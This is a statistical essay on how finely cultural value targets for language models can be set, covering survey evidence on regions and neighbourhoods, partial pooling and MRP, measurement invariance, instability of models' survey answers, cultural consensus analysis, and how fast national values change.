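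Survey data from Western Europe suggest that who lives in a place matters more than the place itself, at least for attitudes to immigration. In 13 countries of the European Social Survey, native-born residents of the largest city were on average 0.10 points more favourable to immigration than villagers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Controlling for education, occupation and a few other characteristics roughly halved the gaps between the largest cities and other places. Within each type of place, professionals with post-secondary education were 0.21 to 0.26 points more favourable than manual workers who had not finished secondary school.

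Following the same people over time gives a better test. In the Swiss Household Panel, which interviews the same households every year, people who moved to a large city were already more supportive of equal opportunities for foreigners before they moved. Their support did not grow measurably in the six years after the move, compared with people who did not move there. This is one question in one small, rich country, so it does not rule out that growing up in Lagos or Mumbai shapes a person's views on religion or family.

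This evidence compares large cities with smaller places, so it doesn't show that Lyon's value profile differs from Marseille's. Much of it also concerns a single political dispute. Even the urban–rural contrast may not matter much to a model's users, since Wightman and colleagues found no clear urban-to-rural pattern in how well models fit Europeans.

### Neighbourhoods

Evidence on the values of neighbourhoods is limited. Researchers have often asked residents what their neighbourhood is like rather than what they believe.

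*Modeling contextual effects using individual-level data and without aggregation*, a study of trust and mutual help among neighbours, comes closest. Its 2,594 respondents were given several statements, including that people in their neighbourhood do not share the same values. About 12 percent of the variation in answers to this statement was between neighbourhoods, but this shows only that neighbours agree somewhat on whether they share values. If everyone in a devout district and everyone in a secular one said their neighbours shared the same values, the question would show no difference between the districts. The estimate is also unstable, at 17 percent in one half of the sample and 11 percent in the other.

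*Does the neighbourhood matter* (Neal, 2021) pooled 126 estimates from 27 studies of how satisfied people are with where they live, and found that neighbourhoods accounted for at most 16 percent of the variation. Satisfaction with a neighbourhood depends directly on its streets, schools and noise, so opinions on religion or child-rearing may vary less between neighbourhoods than satisfaction does. Segregated cities could be an exception, because people of one faith or origin may live close together there.

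It is again hard to rule out composition, meaning that neighbourhoods differ because different kinds of people live in them. *Does neighbourhood context impact on attitudes to inequality* cites research suggesting that people who gain from redistribution, such as residents of social housing, may be more likely to support it. An estate of social housing tenants could therefore favour higher taxes on the rich even if neighbours had no influence on each other's views.

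### What averages and boundaries can hide

Every figure for a region or city is an average, and a reader can easily mistake it for a fact about each person who lives there. This mistake is called the *ecological fallacy*. McSweeney (2013) gives the example of concluding that any Japanese person is collectivist because Japan is supposedly a collectivist country.

The error grows when a profile combines several traits. Imagine a region of 100 people in which 60 are religious, 60 are patriotic and 60 want children to be obedient. The regional profile would be religious, patriotic and strict, but it could be that no resident has all three traits. Forty people could lack the first trait, another forty the second, and the remaining twenty, plus twenty of the others, the third. If the traits were unrelated, about 22 people would have all three. In either case, a model that gave the majority's answer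 to every question would match the regional profile well, but most or even all residents would disagree with it on something.

Boundaries cause a separate problem. Four invented districts form a square and have equal populations:

| District | Graduates | People who value obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 50% | 50% |
| Northeast | 30% | 70% |
| Southwest | 30% | 30% |
| Southeast | 10% | 50% |

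Suppose a government merges the districts into a northern and a southern region. The north has 40 percent graduates and 60 percent who value obedience, and the south has 20 percent and 40 percent, so obedience is more widely valued in the more educated region. If the government instead creates a western and an eastern region, the west has 40 percent graduates and 40 percent who value obedience, and the east has 20 percent and 60 percent, so obedience is less widely valued in the more educated region. If it pairs the districts diagonally, both regions have 30 percent graduates and 50 percent who value obedience.

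The same people live in the same places and hold the same opinions in all three maps, and all three sets of figures are correct. Results for areas depend on how large the areas are and where their boundaries run, which geographers call the *modifiable areal unit problem*. None of the three maps shows whether graduates themselves value obedience more than other people do, and inferring this from regional figures would repeat the ecological fallacy.

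The choice of boundary also affects how well the profiles fit. A single profile of 50 percent is off by 20 points in both the northeast and the southwest. Two profiles, one each for north and south or for west and east, bring every district within 10 points. Two profiles for the diagonal regions fit no better than the single profile.

Real regional scores depend on boundaries of this kind. *ESS/EVS-based Indicators of Cultural Dimensions* scores European regions using NUTS, a classification that the European Union uses for statistics and administration. In *Regional Cultural Differences Within and Across Four Western European Countries*, Waehning, Sirkeci and colleagues describe both cultural differences within countries and similarities across their borders. They also report that regions differ in age, education, marital status and income, and that these differences significantly affect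 value scores. Even a sharp difference between two regions may therefore partly reflect the makeup of their populations.

### Is there a natural level at which to stop?

The between-group share alone cannot identify such a level, because splitting groups further never lowers it. In the example, the division into north and south accounts for 4 percent of the variation in views on obedience, the four districts for 8 percent, and a division into individuals for 100 percent. Even randomly assigned groups of ten people would account for about 10 percent of the variation on average, unless the researcher corrected for chance.

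At a natural level, the benefit of dividing further would drop suddenly. If countries differed a lot and the regions inside them hardly at all, there would be a good case for stopping at the country. The World Values Survey gives some support for this on average. Desmet and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for about six times as much variation as differences between ethnic groups within a country. But this varies by country. Stopping at the nation looks reasonable for Botswana, and for the United States if one compares only large regions, but much less reasonable for Uganda or India.

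The figures for cities and neighbourhoods cannot be compared with those for countries to look for a drop, because the city figures mostly concern immigration and the neighbourhood figures concern trust, satisfaction and what people think of their neighbours. A comparison would require a survey that asked the same value questions of enough people in each neighbourhood of many cities, regions and countries.

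The existing data therefore show no general level at which to stop subdividing. For a given country and set of questions, they can show whether the next division separates groups whose average answers differ. Whether a ten-point difference justifies another profile depends on how closely a profile must match the people it serves.

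## How fine can a target be before the data run out?

If the 20 regions of a country differ in their values, a developer who knew each region's average could set 20 cultural targets, each fitting its region better than the national target does. But the developer has to estimate those averages from a survey, and every further division leaves fewer respondents in each unit. Past some point, the regional targets are further from the regions' true averages than the national figure is.

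An invented example shows where that point lies. A national survey asks 1,200 people whether children should learn obedience, and about half say yes. The true share in each region varies around the national average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the regions lie between 45 and 55 percent.

### When do a region's own data beat the national average?

If a yes counts as 100 and a no as 0, every answer is 50 points from an average of 50. The average answer of n randomly chosen people then has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 50/√n points. Using the national average for every region gives a typical error of 5 points, because the regions differ from it by that much. The national average is itself uncertain by 1.4 points, which is small enough to ignore here.

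The two errors are equal when 50/√n = 5, which gives n = 100. With fewer than 100 respondents in a region, the national average is the better estimate of that region. If each of 20 regions has 60 respondents, the regional averages are typically off by 6.5 points, compared with 5 for the national average. Replacing the national target with 20 regional ones would then make the fit worse on average, even though the regions really differ.

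Mixing the two figures, a method explained below, does better than either:

| Regions | Respondents in each | Error of own data | Error of national average | Error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 2.9 points | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 12 | 100 | 5.0 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 60 | 6.5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 20 | 11.2 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 240 | 5 | 22.4 | 5 | 4.9 |

The threshold of 100 depends on the between-group share of variance, which in this example is 5²/50², or 1 percent. For a share F, the threshold is about (1 − F)/F respondents per region, so it falls to 19 at a share of 5 percent and to eight at 11 percent. Shares of 1, 5 and 11 percent roughly match the regional distances that Muthukrishna and colleagues found in the United States, China and India, respectively, so a survey of a given size can divide India much more finely than the United States.

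Dividing regions further usually requires more people per unit, because the remaining differences are smaller. For example, each region might be split into three districts that typically differ from its average by 3 points. If the developer knew the regional averages exactly, a district's own data would be more accurate only with more than 278 respondents (50²/3²). The survey has 20 per district, and reaching 278 in all 60 districts would take nearly 17,000 people.

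### Mixing local and national data

*Partial pooling* estimates a small group's value by mixing its own data with the average of the larger group it belongs to:

estimate = w × regional average + (1 − w) × national average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true regional averages (5 points), σ is the standard deviation of individual answers (50 points), and n is the number of respondents in the region. With 60 respondents, w = 25 / (25 + 41.7) = 0.375. If 60 percent of them say yes and the national figure is 50 percent, the estimate is 0.375 × 60 + 0.625 × 50, or about 54 percent. With 300 respondents, w rises to 0.75 and the estimate to 57.5 percent.

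τ is not known in advance, but it can be estimated from the survey. If τ is 5 points, the raw averages of 20 regions with 60 respondents each would have a standard deviation of about 8.2 points, because sampling error adds to the true differences. Subtracting the expected sampling variance from the observed variance and taking the square root gives roughly 5 again, with some error. Without this correction, the regions look far more distinctive than they are. The highest of the 20 raw averages would typically be about 15 points above the national average, while that region's true average would be only about 6 points above it.

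Partial pooling is better on average, but not for every region. A region whose true figure is 65 percent gets an estimate of about 56, with a typical error of almost 10 points, compared with 6.5 points using only its own data. The method pulls estimates for the most unusual small groups hardest towards the majority, and these may be the groups for which someone wanted a separate cultural target.

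A refinement is to pull each region towards what its population would lead one to expect, instead of towards the national average. *Multilevel regression with poststratification*, or MRP, does this in three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts an individual's answer from traits such as age, sex and education, plus an effect for each region. Partial pooling keeps the regional effects from following the noise.
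2. Use the model to predict the answer of every type of person in every region, for example women under 30 with a degree in region 7.
3. Average these predictions within each region, weighting each type by its number in the census.

Suppose half of a region's 60 respondents are graduates, but the census shows that only 20 percent of its residents are. The model predicts that 40 percent of graduates and 55 percent of other residents will say yes. Weighting these predictions by the sample's mix would give 47.5 percent, while weighting them by the census gives 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 55 = 52 percent.

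Political scientists developed MRP because national surveys were too small for local questions. In *How Should We Measure District-Level Public Opinion?*, Warshaw and Rodden (2010) wrote that, for this reason, "strikingly little is known" about opinion in American legislative districts. In *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?*, Lax and Phillips (2009) compared MRP with splitting national surveys by state. They used more than 100 surveys on gay rights and data from the 1988 presidential election, and found that both methods worked well under optimal conditions. MRP has since become the usual choice for small units. *Public Opinion in Subnational Politics* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2019) describes how it helped researchers study opinion in cities as well as states and districts.

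MRP's reach is still open to argument. In *mister p whats its secret sauce* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Lax, Phillips and Yair Ghitza respond to a paper by Buttice and Highton, who had run many more validity checks on the method. MRP assumes that graduates in one region resemble graduates elsewhere apart from a regional shift, so it can't detect a view that only the graduates of one city hold. It also needs census counts for every type of person, and some countries don't count religion or ethnicity.

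### Fourteen million kinds of person

A developer might set targets not only for places but also for combinations of traits, such as devout, rural women over 60. Fifteen traits with three levels each make 3¹⁵, or 14,348,907, combinations. A survey of 1,200 people would leave at least 99.99 percent of them empty. Even if the world's population were spread evenly across them, each would contain only about 570 people.

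There is much less to estimate if the effects of traits add up. Suppose devout people are 20 percentage points more likely than non-religious people to value obedience, and people over 60 are 10 points more likely than the young. If these effects add, devout people over 60 are 30 points more likely than young non-religious people, and no one needs to survey that group separately. Each three-level trait then requires two effects, one for each level other than the baseline, so fifteen traits require 30. But the sum is wrong if age matters only among the non-religious. When the effect of one trait depends on another, the two have an *interaction*, and allowing one between every pair of traits adds 420 effects.

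Wightman and colleagues found that interactions between social traits add little when predicting how well models fit Europeans. This gives some indirect support for simply adding the traits' separate effects. The support is indirect because their score averages over more than 40 questions, so an interaction that raises agreement on one question and lowers it on another would cancel out. They also cite studies of values themselves, which disagree about how much the effects of traits differ between countries. Miles and Yeh (2022) found that the effects of demographic traits vary significantly between countries, whereas Vilar, Liu and Gouveia (2020) found that culture hardly changes the effects of age and gender. Adding effects is therefore a reasonable starting point within a country, but applying effects measured in one country to another is riskier.

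Some of the sampling problem remains even when effects are additive. With 1,200 respondents spread evenly over three levels of a trait, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The number of distinct profiles doesn't fall either, because 30 additive effects can still combine into 14 million different predictions.

### Does the question mean the same thing everywhere?

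A larger sample reduces only random error. If a translator renders "obedience" with a word closer to "good manners", ten more people in every hundred may choose it, and surveying 10,000 people instead of 60 will only measure that false gap more precisely. Partial pooling can't distinguish the false gap from true regional variation, so it may even give local figures more weight.

*Measurement invariance* means that a question or index works in the same way in every group. Researchers distinguish three levels of it:

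- **Configural invariance:** the same questions belong together in every group. If wanting obedient children goes with religious faith in one country but not in another, an index that combines them measures different things in the two places.
- **Metric invariance:** a given difference in the underlying value changes people's answers by the same amount in every group. Researchers can then compare, for example, how strongly age is related to the value.
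- **Scalar invariance:** people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, wherever they live. Comparing the averages of countries or regions requires this.

Wightman and colleagues report that Alemán and Woods (2016) doubt whether the World Values Survey achieves even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) did find metric invariance for the 21 portraits in the European Social Survey, but that is still one level short of what comparing averages requires.

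Welzel and Inglehart, whose cultural map relies on the World Values Survey, reject this standard. They argue that an index can be valid for countries even if its items correlate weakly among individuals, provided that national averages relate to other national characteristics as theory predicts. This argument has some force for countries, because there are dozens to compare and each average is based on a thousand or more people. It is much weaker for a district with 20 respondents or for a single person. The finer the target, the more its accuracy depends on each person understanding the question in the same way.

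### Can a language model fill the gaps?

Where survey data are thin, a developer might ask a language model what people in a place think. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested this for whole societies in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how acceptable 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, were in each of ten situations. Each combination of behaviour and situation had a median of 54 ratings per society. Their correction for sampling noise implies that a little under a fifth of the variance between societies was noise, so 54 ratings were enough to show most of the differences between whole societies.

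GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated the average rating in every society. The differences they estimated between societies were on average less than half as large as the measured ones. Their estimates were also poor predictors of which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with an average correlation between 0.23 and 0.33 across scenarios. Correcting for noise raised this only to between 0.26 and 0.40, so limited data explain little of the failure.

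Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a clean test because respondents in both countries received the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the measured difference between them, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. The survey used convenience samples that averaged 70 percent students, so it may misstate the difference between the two populations. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates across societies. If models can't reliably estimate how two countries differ, there is little reason to trust their estimates for districts that few people have written about.

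### How steady are a model's own answers?

A developer also has to check whether a finished model matches its target, usually by giving it the survey. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, showed that this check can be fragile. They gave 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change alters the meaning of a question. Yet the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the averages of the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

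Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. The model ranked the countries when it had to favour one, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option. Khan and colleagues describe survey methods as unreliable in their current form but not "fundamentally invalid", and recommend that researchers register their tests in advance.

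Later work has separated several sources of instability:

- **Option order:** in tests of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured how often a model gave its most common answer across different versions of a question. For questions about values and opinions, the figure was 93 percent when they swapped in synonyms but only 33 percent when they reordered the options. Answers to factual questions were steadier overall.
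- **Framing:** Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether homosexuality is justifiable, using 29 variants of the standard instruction. Its answer differed from the one it gave to the standard version in 25 of them.
- **Random sampling:** *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that one common measure of alignment needs about 100 samples before it settles. This source of noise can be small, though. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, found that GPT-5.1's accuracy varied little between runs, by about a seventh of the improvement that came from describing the user to it.

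In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models and concluded that the resulting profiles mostly reflect the questionnaires. If agreeing with an item always counts as a sign of extraversion, a model that tends to agree with everything will look consistently extraverted. Reversing half the items, so that agreeing with them counts against extraversion, would expose this habit. The tests did not cover cultural values, but value questionnaires can have the same problem.

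Other studies find that models' value profiles are partly stable. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two defensible actions in 225 scenarios based on the two axes of the cultural map. The models chose the secular or emancipative action 80 percent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57 percent when acting as a user's agent. Even so, the ranking of the models was more consistent across roles, topics, languages and sampling settings than chance would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes, although some models in the middle of the ranking moved by 9 to 14 places. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) likewise describes profiles as "neither arbitrary prompt artefacts nor prompt invariant".

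These results are compatible. A model's absolute score depends heavily on how the questions are asked, but large differences between models tend to persist when all models are asked in the same way. However, Didenko and colleagues did not test whether their ranking holds when the prompts are reworded, which is one of the changes that shifted models' results in other tests.

### Are neighbouring groups further apart than the noise?

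National surveys are often large enough to tell countries apart. With 1,000 respondents in each country, even a gap of about 4.5 percentage points on a yes/no question is unlikely to be chance.

The survey usually can't distinguish between two of the invented regions. They typically differ by about 7 points, but with 60 respondents in each, the measured gap has a standard error of 9 points. A measured gap would have to be at least about 18 points to stand out from chance. Someone using the survey to guess which of two regions valued obedience more would be right about 71 percent of the time. Detecting a 7-point gap reliably would take roughly 800 people per region, or 16,000 in all. Combining many questions reduces the number of people needed, if the regions differ consistently across them.

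The noise in models' answers is even larger. Khan and colleagues often shifted answers by more than 11 points on a 100-point scale by changing the format, which is more than twice the standard deviation between the invented regions. A developer can reduce this noise by giving two value-variant models the same questions, with many wordings and every order of the options, and comparing their average answers. But even a perfect measurement of the model would leave the regional target uncertain. With 60 respondents per region, a target is typically off by 4 points after partial pooling, so a model that matched it exactly could still be further from the region's people than one that kept the national average.

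## Does a group have one shared set of values, and does it stay the same?

A group's average answers are a good target for a model only if its members agree to some extent and their values are fairly stable. If the group consists of two opposed camps, even a model that matches the average precisely may represent nobody in it. If values are changing, the average may be out of date by the time people use the model.

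Answers to a single question can vary widely because people scatter around a common outlook or because they follow two different ones. The within-country variation described earlier therefore does not show whether a group shares one outlook. To tell, researchers have to look at how people's answers to many questions are related.

### Finding a shared culture without knowing its answers

Anthropologists met this problem in fieldwork. A visitor who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious gets conflicting replies and has no list of the locally correct answers to check them against. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) offered a solution called *cultural consensus theory*. It assumes that a group shares one set of answers, the "answer key", and that each member either knows a given answer, with a probability called the member's *competence*, or guesses. People who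 know the key well often agree with one another, so researchers can use the pattern of agreement to infer both the key and how well each member knows it.

For true-or-false questions, the method goes as follows:

1. For every pair of respondents, find the share of questions, M, on which they gave the same answer.
2. Correct for guessing. Two people who only guess agree half the time, so the corrected agreement is 2M − 1. It is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for chance, and negative for people who agree less often than chance.
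3. Put the results in a table with one row and one column per respondent. If the theory holds, each entry is the product of the two people's competences, so three or more respondents are enough to work out everyone's competence.
4. Calculate the table's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement follows a single pattern. By custom, researchers accept that there is one shared culture if the largest is at least three times the second. Everyone should also follow the main pattern in the same direction.
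5. Estimate the answer key, giving more weight to the answers of more competent respondents.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla answer 20 questions about raising children, and each pair agrees on 18, which gives a corrected agreement of 0.8. Dan agrees with each of them on only 14, which gives 0.4.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
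| Carla | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Dan | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 2.86, 0.74, 0.2 and 0.2. The first is 3.9 times the second, so the four people count as one culture. Ana's competence is √0.8, or about 0.89, and Dan's is 0.4 / 0.89, or about 0.45. Dan shares the culture but follows it less closely than the others.

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben agree on 18 questions, as do Carla and Dan, but members of different pairs agree on only ten, no more than chance. The two largest eigenvalues are then both 1.8, and the test fails because there are two answer keys. If the pairs are opposites and agree with each other on only two questions, the largest eigenvalue is 3.4 and the other three are each 0.2. The ratio is high, at 17 to 1, but there is still no consensus. Only the signs of people's scores on the main pattern reveal the split, because one pair follows that pattern and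 the other follows its reverse.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. It estimated each student's competence only from how much the students agreed with each other, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with their real scores. With only four students, two of whom did rather badly, the method still identified 37 of the 40 correct answers. With all 41 it got one wrong, because it finds what a group believes, whether or not it is true, and most students believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

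In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious ones. The main pattern in their answers accounted for 69 percent of the variation and the next for 8 percent, which indicates a clear consensus. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they need hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23 and 20 percent. Eleven people followed the main pattern in reverse, and the other 12 did not share a single set of answers either. A group can therefore agree on one topic but not on a closely related one, so a developer would have to check for consensus topic by topic.

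Where a consensus exists, small groups are much easier to study. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine respondents with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to establish the group's shared answers to at least 95 percent of true-or-false questions with 99 percent confidence. Estimating what share of a region holds an opinion takes far more people, because of sampling error. A small survey may therefore be able to identify a village's shared rules about greeting elders, even if it can't measure how the village is divided over abortion.

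However, Romney and colleagues designed the theory for shared knowledge and wrote that preferences would need other models. Someone who thinks children should argue back may still know that the neighbours disapprove. The theory therefore suits the question "What do people here consider proper?" better than "What do you consider proper?", and the two questions can produce different targets. In value surveys, "competence" is better read as how typical a person's answers are.

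Later researchers have loosened some of the requirements. Weller's *Cultural consensus theory* (2007) describes an informal version that needs fewer assumptions, and *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes a model that allows one population to have several answer keys.

### Do models reproduce the agreement that people have?

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied consensus analysis to 12 topics from the seventh round of the World Values Survey. They compared five "single-culture" countries, which have little ethnic diversity (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands), with five more diverse "multi-culture" countries (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). For each country, they then had ten models answer as someone from there would, using six wordings of the instruction, and treated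 the 60 resulting sets of answers as a separate population. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and several versions of Llama and Qwen, all less capable than the leading models of 2026.

The table shows how often the models' consensus answer matched the people's. It also shows the gap between the share of variation the main pattern explained among models and the share it explained among people. A positive gap means the models agree with one another more than people do.

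| Topic | Same answer, multi-culture | Same answer, single-culture | Gap in agreement, multi-culture | Gap in agreement, single-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +17 points | +18 points |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +23 | +12 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +20 | +15 |
| Economic values | 28% | 32% | +14 | +8 |
| Ethical values | 34% | 50% | −10 | −22 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −3 | −31 |

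On religion and corruption, the models identified the consensus among people but overstated how strong it was. On science and economic values, the models agreed with one another more than people did, but mostly on different answers from the people's. On well-being in the single-culture countries, people agreed with one another much more than the models did. But the well-being questions are about how often a family went without food, medicine or shelter, so agreement in Japan or the Netherlands may reflect comfortable lives more than shared values.

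That topic was also the only one on which the gap differed significantly between the two sets of countries after correction for multiple tests. The two sets did not differ significantly in how often the models found the right consensus, but with only five countries in each, only large differences could be detected.

Part of the excess agreement comes from the study's design. Each model supplied six of the 60 sets of answers, and telling a model to answer as someone from Peru encourages it to give the typical Peruvian reply every time. To measure consensus, the study also uses a formula for competence that drops the minus sign, so a person whose answers run opposite to the main pattern can score as high as one whose answers follow it. Pothugunta and Lalor do not report the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second either. Their figures are useful for comparing models with people, but they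 do not show which topics have a single consensus in a given country.

Simulated people can pass the consensus test too easily. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used survey data to write four personas for each of 20 countries, representing a young, a middle-aged and an older resident and the country as a whole. Every country's panel showed a single consensus, although its members split on about one dilemma in ten. But the same model generated all four personas' answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that the country's people agree.

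### What to aim at when a group is split

Suppose 55 percent of a group think a child should obey a grandparent without argument, and 45 percent think the child should be free to argue back. A developer could design a model to match the average, the majority view or the whole spread of answers, and the model would behave differently in each case.

If obedience counts as 1 and arguing back as 0, the average is 0.55. A model designed to match that average would take a middle position in every conversation, perhaps that the child should usually obey but may sometimes object. Nobody in this group holds that view, though some on both sides might tolerate it.

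A model that followed the majority view would always recommend obedience, which would suit the 55 percent of the group who favor it but not the rest. Its advice would reverse if 6 percent of the group stopped favoring obedience.

If 55 percent of a group favors obedience and 45 percent favors arguing back, a model designed to reproduce that split would recommend obedience in 55 of every 100 conversations and arguing back in the rest, so a parent who asked twice might get opposite advice. The model's answers would match the group's as a whole, but they would agree with a randomly chosen member only 50.5 percent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²).

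| Target | People who hear their own view | Average squared misfit | Reproduces the 55/45 split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0% | 0.25 | No |
| Majority | 55% | 0.45 | No |
| Spread | 50.5% | 0.50 | Yes |

Each target scores best on one of the three measures, so a developer who chooses a measure effectively chooses a target. The model could also present both views in one answer and say roughly how many people hold each. This would preserve the spread of views without giving contradictory advice, but it would not tell the parent what to do.

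In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) define cultural alignment as matching the distribution of judgments within a community. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to measure it. The estimated values shifted when they restricted the sample to some subgroups. Models that simulated these communities produced a narrower range of views than the people in them held. This loss of individual differences also matters when a model is meant to match a single person.

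The study found that general value questionnaires only weakly predicted what people put first in concrete situations, and that a person's priorities could reverse from one topic to another. This is a problem for all three targets. Someone who endorses obedience in general may still side with a daughter who refuses the career her parents chose, so a model that matches the average or the spread of questionnaire answers could still give unsuitable advice about the daughter. However, participants answered only questions that they had rated as important, realistic and distinctive of their culture, so these questions probably make the four communities look more different than everyday requests would.

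Dao-Sy and colleagues try a fourth option, an answer that no part of the group strongly rejects. If three age groups mildly favour something and the fourth is strongly against it, the average may still be mildly in favour. Their method therefore penalises an adjustment for moving away from one persona more than it rewards an equal move towards another. They tested it on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. On the two models where they could compare the rules using identical persona answers, the full method beat averaging and majority voting, but it also used a running average of earlier decisions for the country, which the other two did not. Most of the improvement came from the personas and that running average, and little came from the extra protection for dissenters. The score measured closeness to each country's average preferences, so the test could not show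 whether the average is the right target.

### How fast do values change?

The World Values Survey repeats some questions in every round, and the answers show how long a target value profile lasts. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) tracked 40 of these questions across 76 countries from 1981 to 2022, using answers from 406,185 people. The study scaled the answers to each question from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured the spread of the national averages in each round.

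National averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, with the largest changes on questions about tolerance and obedience. The spread grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 percent on euthanasia, and 42 percent on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

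With a tolerance of ten percentage points, a single profile halfway between the first two figures would have suited both national averages, missing each by 3.5 points. A profile halfway between the recent figures would miss each by 15.5 points, so two profiles would now be needed, even though the groups have not been divided more finely.

This divergence has slowed. In 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values became more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not significantly more so in the 2010s. Neighbouring countries also became more alike even as values diverged worldwide, so a regional profile may have become more useful and a worldwide one less useful. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which grew in some and shrank in others, so divergence between countries does not mean that each one is becoming more united.

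Individual values can change much faster than these overall trends. In Hong Kong, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19 percent in 2000 to 52 percent in 2021, while in Canada it fell from 53 to 47 percent. If Hong Kong's change was steady, a target that was accurate at the start would have been off by ten points after about six years. At Canada's pace, that would have taken more than thirty years. How soon a target should be updated therefore depends on the country and the question.

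### Changed minds or a changed population?

A country's average values can shift even if nobody changes their mind. If 60 percent of an older generation and 30 percent of a younger one value obedience, and each generation makes up half the adults, the national figure is 45 percent. If the older generation shrinks to a quarter of the adults over the next twenty years, and new adults think like the younger generation, the figure falls to 37.5 percent.

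Migration can have a similar effect. If 40 percent of a country's existing residents value obedience and 70 percent of newcomers do, the national figure rises to 43 percent once newcomers make up a tenth of the population. The rise will last if the newcomers' children keep their parents' views, but it will fade within a generation if they answer like other locals.

How a developer should update a value profile depends on why the national average changed. If only the mix of generations or origins has changed, a separate profile for each group still fits its members, and new census figures are enough to correct the average. If people have changed their minds, the developer needs a new survey. Researchers can partly separate the two causes by following people born in the same years through successive surveys. If each birth cohort keeps giving the same answers while the national average moves,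 the change is more likely to come from younger people replacing older ones than from people changing their minds.

Jackson and Medvedev's analysis does not separate these causes. They mention migration and political change, such as Hong Kong's transfer to China in 1997, as possible contributors. They also suggest that generational change may yet make rich Gulf states more secular, but consider it equally possible that religion has become part of those countries' national identity. Anyone who predicts that Qatar will follow the trend of wealthy Western countries is assuming the first explanation.

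### How old are the targets?

Much of the evidence behind today's cultural targets comes from people who answered years ago:

| Data | When gathered | What researchers used them for |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic shares of countries | Around 2000 | Choosing single- and multi-culture countries (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) |
| World Values Survey and European Values Study | 1981–2008 | Comparing countries with ethnic groups (Desmet and colleagues) |
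| World Values Survey | 2005–2014 | Cultural distances between countries (Muthukrishna and colleagues) |
| Moral Machine experiment | Published in 2018 | Scoring models on crash dilemmas (Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) |
| World Values Survey, seventh round | Complete by 2022 | Measuring consensus on 12 topics (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) |
| European Social Survey | 2023–2024 | Measuring how well models fit Europeans (Wightman and colleagues) |

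Even decades-old data may still give the rough order of distances between countries, since wealth has been the strongest correlate of similar values in nearly every survey round. A target for one question in one country goes out of date sooner, as the Hong Kong figures show.

Averaging several survey years, as Tao and colleagues do for the cultural map, makes an estimate less noisy but also less current. The midpoint of Australia's first and latest figures for obedience is 28.5 percent, more than ten points above the latest figure. When a value is changing quickly, the latest survey alone may be the better target, even though its sampling error is larger.

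### Can a model move its own target?

A model that advises millions of people might change the values it is supposed to match. Suppose the model always gives the majority view to the group split 55 to 45 over obedience, and each year 2 percent of the people it contradicts adopt its answer. The majority would grow from 55 to about 63 percent in ten years. The next survey would show a better match between the model and the group because the group's values had moved towards the model's answers.

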